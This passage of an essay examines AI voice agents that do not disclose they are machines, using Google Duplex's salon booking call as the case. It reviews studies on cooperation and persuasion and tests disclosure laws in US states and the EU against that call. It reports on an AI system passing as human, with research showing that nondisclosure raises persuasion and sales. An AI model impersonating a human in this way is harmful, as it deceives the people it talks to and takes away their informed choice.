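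The best-known evidence comes from *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), which gives Duplex as its motivating example. The researchers had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. About half the participants played another person, and the rest played a bot that learned as it played. Within each group, the researchers told roughly half the participants truthfully whether their partner was a person or a bot, and lied to the others.

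People cooperated 46 per cent of the time with bots and 41 per cent with humans, whatever they believed about their partner. The bots did better mainly because they kept cooperation going, while it declined between humans. But believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the bots' advantage. The difference was not significant in the first round but appeared from the second. The researchers also told 190 people that they would be better off treating the bot like a human, which made essentially no difference.

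They saw a dilemma in this, because a bot cannot ask for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot. People would have to agree in advance to a general policy of letting machines deceive them, much as orchestras agreed to hear musicians from behind a screen. Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, told Intagliata, in *Bots Outperform Humans if They Impersonate Us*, that the people machines would deceive "are the ones who ultimately have to make that choice". No receptionists had made that choice in 2018. The orchestra comparison is also weaker than it seems, because the jury knows the screen is there. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, commenting on the study for Nature Middle East (2019), hoped people would have a right to know they are dealing with a bot in most situations, and at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

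The experiment is a poor model of the salon call because the players had a reason to cheat each other, while the receptionist and the caller both wanted an appointment. The players also couldn't talk, and talking can greatly increase cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 234 people, most of whom played against a chatbot based on GPT-5.2. Without conversation, they cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds. A single chat before each game raised that to 84 per cent. When people could chat before every round, their cooperation rate was about eight percentage points higher with the AI than with a human, though that gap was only marginally significant and faded in later games.

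The penalty hasn't disappeared, however. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), men cooperated 58 per cent of the time with a partner they believed to be human, 51 per cent with a supposed language model and 42 per cent with a supposed rule-based program. Women cooperated more with the supposed rule-based program than with the supposed language model. How people respond to being told that they are dealing with a machine evidently depends on who they are and what kind of machine it is.

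The objection has its strongest support in research on phone calls, which are closer to Duplex's work than games are. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, from INFORMS, describes them as customers of a financial services company. Bots that didn't disclose what they were sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by more than 79.7 per cent. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

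Disclosure had an enormous effect, but it defeated the seller's purpose, not the customer's. A customer who will buy a financial product from a person but not from a machine is denied information she cares about if the machine doesn't disclose what it is. Later disclosure reduced the effect, as one would expect, but a customer who finds out after the conversation can't use the information during it. Customers with experience of AI also reacted less strongly, so the effect may be smaller today.

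A fairer comparison is a call that both sides might want. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, randomly assigned 11,000 Chinese truck drivers to different versions of a bot that phoned to offer them loads. When the bot introduced itself as AI, drivers were about 11 percentage points less likely to respond, but the paper's online appendix shows no measurable fall in their intention to accept a load.

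Xu and colleagues also tested interjections and fillers such as "um". A bot that used them and disclosed that it was AI got about as many responses as a plain bot that disclosed nothing, and its drivers were 15 points more likely to intend to accept. Its response rate was between five and six points lower than that of a bot that also used them but didn't disclose that it was AI, while acceptance was no lower. One weakness of the test is that the bot said "I am the dispatcher" straight after saying it was AI. That sounds like a person's job, so some drivers may not have taken in the disclosure.

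This is roughly the evidence that Google never published, and it helps Google. Fillers made the calls more successful, so the case that they are necessary is stronger than Selinger's standard at first suggests. But Xu and colleagues attribute this success to greater trust, and they found that drivers revealed more information to a bot that used fillers. A company will see that as an improvement, but for Selinger it is the problem, because an "uh" gives a driver no reason to think that the bot will handle his information well.

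Disclosure may do little to counter such trust. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that tried to change their minds about a policy issue. A prominent notice that it was an AI made practically no difference, and people who saw it still shifted their views by 13.1 points. When people also learned from the notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and what its instructions were, the shift fell to 6.3 points. People who open a chat window may assume they are talking to software anyway, so they probably learned less from the plain notice than a receptionist would. But if Duplex had phoned the salon to sell something, hearing "I'm an automated system" might not have protected the receptionist much unless she also knew what the caller was trying to get her to do.

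## Disclosure laws since 2018, tested on the salon call

When Duplex phoned the salon, no US state required a bot to reveal what it was. California became the first to do so on 1 July 2019, according to Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*. Other states and the European Union have since adopted rules, but most would still allow the salon call. Legislators mainly wanted to protect customers from sellers' machines, and Duplex was calling for a customer. The test for each rule is whether it would forbid the same undisclosed call today to a salon where the rule applies.

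### California's bot law and the free-speech objection

California legislators were already considering Senate Bill 1001 when Google played its recordings. The original bill would have banned using a social bot to interact with people online without disclosing that it was a bot. Online platforms would have had to let users report suspected bots, and then decide within 72 hours whether to label or remove them.

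The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, opposed this version about two weeks after the Duplex demonstration. It argued that a bot's output is often a person's own speech, passed through a program. An artist might write a bot whose effect depends on readers not knowing it is a bot. US courts protect anonymous speech, and EFF thought the state could hardly enforce a labelling rule without unmasking some anonymous people. It also expected platforms to mistake some people for bots. For example, software that detects bots by typing rhythm can mislabel a disabled person who dictates posts.

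EFF wanted legislators to explain, for any such rule, why it matters that the speaker is a bot. It did not think that mistaking a bot for a human was enough of a harm by itself. This conflicts with Selinger's argument about consent, in which the missing knowledge is itself the wrong. But EFF accepted that Duplex might be a case where labelling makes sense, and its objections have little force there because the salon call was not art and Google knew its own caller was a machine.

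The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), met most of these objections by covering much less. It applies only to people who use a bot to communicate online with a person in California and intend to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. Their purpose must also be to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A poetry bot therefore doesn't have to be identified as a bot. A clear and conspicuous disclosure removes liability. The final text also drops the 72-hour duty and places no duty on companies that provide online platforms.

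Duplex can avoid California's 2018 bot disclosure law when it calls the salon. The law defines a bot as an automated online account, and "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or application, but the receptionist answered a phone. Even if a court stretched "application" to include the Google Assistant, the law also requires deception about the content of the communication, and the request for an appointment was genuine. The law's limit to sales and votes matters less, because booking a haircut is at least a step towards buying one.

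SB 1001 sets no penalty of its own. Mondaq noted that it gives individuals no right to sue, though they or regulators might try a claim under California's unfair competition law. A bill to amend SB 1001 stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

### Robocall rules

Phone calls come under an older federal law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are artificial. Its reason, quoted in JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions*, was that "a person is not speaking them", which is also true of Duplex's voice.

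Callers who use such a voice need the recipient's prior consent, except in emergencies or where an exemption applies. But this requirement covers only residential lines, mobile numbers and certain other specified lines, according to the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026). A stylist who takes bookings on her mobile therefore has more protection than a salon with an ordinary business landline.

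The FCC also requires artificial-voice messages to identify whoever is responsible for the call, and it can fine callers who break its rules. If the FCC treats a two-way conversation as an artificial-voice message, the salon call would probably be unlawful, because Duplex mentioned "a client" and never named Google. Google could fix that by having Duplex say "I'm calling from Google", but the receptionist would still not know that the caller was a machine.

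The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) proposed to close this gap by requiring callers to tell consumers when a call is AI-generated. The draft order the FCC released in September 2026 mainly covers how people withdraw consent to robocalls, and its summary includes no such requirement. A bill in the current Congress would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to emulate a human, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts*.

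California has gone further for calls made by automatic dialling devices. *Public Utilities Code section 2874* requires a live human to speak before the device plays its message. The person must name the business, ask whether the recipient consents to hear the message, and say so if it uses an AI-generated voice. According to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*, the AI-voice requirement took effect on 1 January 2025, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. If this law applied to Duplex, Google would need an employee to phone the salon and introduce the machine, which would defeat much of Duplex's purpose.

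The AI provision that California added through AB 2905 probably doesn't apply to the salon call. The California State Assembly's *AB 2905*, an analysis of the bill, describes the device covered as equipment that can store or generate phone numbers and play a prerecorded message, but Duplex composed its replies during the call. An earlier draft of the bill would have widened this definition to include artificial voices, which might have covered Duplex. In *AB 2905*, a committee's analysis of that draft, Emilio Perez warned that the change could affect lawful robocalls and recommended a disclosure instead. The statute refers throughout to a prerecorded message, though some law firms' summaries make it sound as if it covers any AI voice on the phone.

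Pennsylvania's new telemarketing law has the opposite limitation. It covers artificial voices and calls to businesses such as the salon, but Data Privacy and Security Insider's *PA's New Telemarketing Law Dials In on Texts and Robocalls* (2026) describes it as limited to calls that try to sell something or gather information for a later sale. By that description, the law would not cover the salon call, because Duplex was calling to buy a service.

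### State laws written for customers

Maine's law comes closest in the United States to the rule Selinger wants. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) covers "aural" as well as written conversation. Unlike California's bot law, it doesn't depend on what the company intended. A business that uses a chatbot in trade must tell consumers clearly and conspicuously that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable consumer might think it was. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) notes that nobody has to prove a consumer was misled. The law took effect in September 2025. The state attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $1,000, according to CompliancePoint's *Maine’s New AI Transparency Law*.

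Duplex would have misled almost any reasonable consumer, but the receptionist was not a consumer, because she was at work, arranging to sell a haircut. If the salon had used a machine to answer its phone, it would have had to tell the caller that it was a machine.

The general federal ban on deceptive business practices has a similar limit. DLA Piper explains that the ban requires disclosure only when a chatbot's presence is unexpected and likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product. The receptionist didn't expect a machine, but she wasn't choosing a product.

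Utah's main duty is weaker. The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a supplier that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it if the other person asks, and the question must be "clear and unambiguous". A confused "What's that?", like the Post reporter's, would probably not count. The salon's receptionist had no reason to ask, so even if Google counted as a supplier, it would not have had to disclose the AI. Like the Stanford group's shibboleth rule, the law doesn't help people who have no reason to ask.

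Utah is stricter with licensed occupations. People providing services in these occupations must disclose their use of AI aloud at the start of any high-risk spoken interaction, such as one involving medical or financial advice. Fines run up to $2,500 per violation. The state also encourages early disclosure in other interactions by protecting companies from enforcement if their AI clearly identifies itself as AI at the start and throughout.

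Newer laws in Colorado and Iowa require operators of conversational AI services to tell people the service is AI, according to Taft's *The Big Long List of U.S. AI Laws* (2026). These laws concern people who use such a service, and the receptionist wasn't a user, since somebody else was using Duplex to call her. New Jersey requires bots to identify themselves at the start of an interaction, but DLA Piper reads this as applying only when the interaction involves selling or advertising merchandise or real estate.

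### The European rule

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies regardless of who is buying. A provider, the company that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, must design the system so that people who interact with it directly are told it is AI. The notice must be clear and distinguishable, and must come no later than the start of the interaction. In the salon call, the provider is Google, and the receptionist is as entitled to the notice as the user who wants the haircut.

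The duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine has applied since 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and delayed other parts of the Act, but Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* and Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) both confirm that Article 50 took effect on schedule apart from certain deferred obligations. Within Article 50, the amendments delayed only the requirement for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, which existing systems did not have to meet until 2 December 2026.

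The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list, among the AI agents that Article 50 covers, those that deal with people while "making bookings", as Duplex did on the salon call. On the phone, the Commission expects an explicit spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A distinctive tone isn't enough by itself, nor is a vague reference to an "assistant". The system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused.

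Google might invoke two exceptions. The first applies when it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with a machine. The Commission would limit it to cases that leave almost no doubt, and it treats a human-sounding voice as a reason to think the exception doesn't apply. It doesn't matter that people generally know such systems exist. Most of O'Neal's listeners took Duplex for a human, so this exception would fail.

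The second exception covers research and testing before a product's release, which is roughly what Google was doing in May 2018. But the Commission does not extend it to tests in real-world conditions, and Pichai told his audience that Duplex was calling a real salon. Another exception, for systems that the law authorises to investigate crime, would not apply to the salon call.

The undisclosed call would therefore breach Article 50. Anyone affected can complain to the authorities, and fines go up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two.

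Under the guidelines, an agent should also name the person it is acting for. Duplex did this only when it gave the name Lisa for the appointment. This guidance is less secure than the duty to disclose the machine, which is in the Act itself. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

### How Google's calls begin in 2026

Google now offers automated calls through Search and Maps that book appointments, check restaurant wait times, and ask local businesses about prices and availability for customers. Google tells businesses that it records and monitors the calls. When the price-checking feature appeared in 2025, TechSpot reported in *Hate calling businesses?* that each call opens by announcing that it is from an automated Google system calling on behalf of a user.

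Google publishes sample wording for the calls it makes to check facts about businesses. In one example from Google's *Help protect against fraudulent calls and texts*, the voice says it is helping people find restaurants, adds, "This is an automated service from Google, and this call is recorded", and asks whether the restaurant has vegetarian dishes. An earlier version of the page, Google's *Help protect against fraudulent calls*, has nearly the same line in a pandemic-era example about eating indoors. The introduction now regularly includes the word "automated", which was missing from the operator's call to Cafe Prague.

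This opening is much better than the one the salon got, but it might not satisfy the Commission. The receptionist would understand from "automated" that the voice isn't a person, but recorded menus are automated too, so she might not expect a system that can hold a conversation. "On behalf of a user" doesn't identify the user.

The disclosure is more useful because the receptionist can refuse future calls, either by telling the machine "Please stop calling my business" or by changing a setting in the salon's Google profile. But she may also want to know if the call is being used to compare businesses. Retail Insider's *When the first customer to call your business is an AI Assistant* (2026) warns that if staff say they need to check with the owner, the customer may see this in a summary and choose a competitor. A receptionist who knows only that the call is automated might give that answer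 to be careful, without realizing it could lose the salon a customer.

Google's announcement that the caller is automated goes further than most of these US laws require, so the company could weaken it again. Article 50 of the EU AI Act would prevent that, and it is the only rule here that clearly forbids the undisclosed salon call. But it does not currently govern the service that grew out of that call, because Google makes calls for customers only in the United States, excluding Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska.

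### The rules against Selinger's standard

Article 50 requires the disclosure Selinger asked for. The Commission says it is meant to help people make informed decisions and adjust how far they trust a system, which is close to the point of Selinger's comparison with the warning on a car mirror. Maine requires a similar notice, but only for consumers. California's robocall law goes further than Selinger's proposal by requiring a person to introduce the message and the recipient to consent, but it covers only prerecorded messages. Utah's general rule and SB 1001 require less than he asked for, and the FCC's rule requires a company's name instead.

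None of these rules includes Selinger's other demand, that designers keep human-like features to a minimum. Even in Europe, designers can let an AI caller say "um" any number of times, provided it has properly disclosed that it is AI.

| Rule | Who must disclose, and to whom | When | Penalty | Undisclosed salon call | Selinger's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | User of an online bot, to people it deceives over a sale or vote | Not specified | None in the text | Allowed | Less |
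| FCC identification rule | Caller with an artificial voice, to the person called | During the call | FCC fines | Probably forbidden, because Google is not named | Less: no mention of a machine |
| California robocall law | Caller with a prerecorded message, to the person called | Before the message, by a live human | Up to $500 | Probably allowed | More, but for few calls |
| Maine | Business, to a consumer who may be misled | Not specified | Up to $1,000 | Allowed | Similar, for consumers only |
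| Utah, general rule | Supplier, to a person in a consumer transaction | When clearly asked | Up to $2,500 | Allowed | Less |
| EU Article 50 | Provider, to anyone the AI deals with directly | By the start of the interaction | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Forbidden | Yes |
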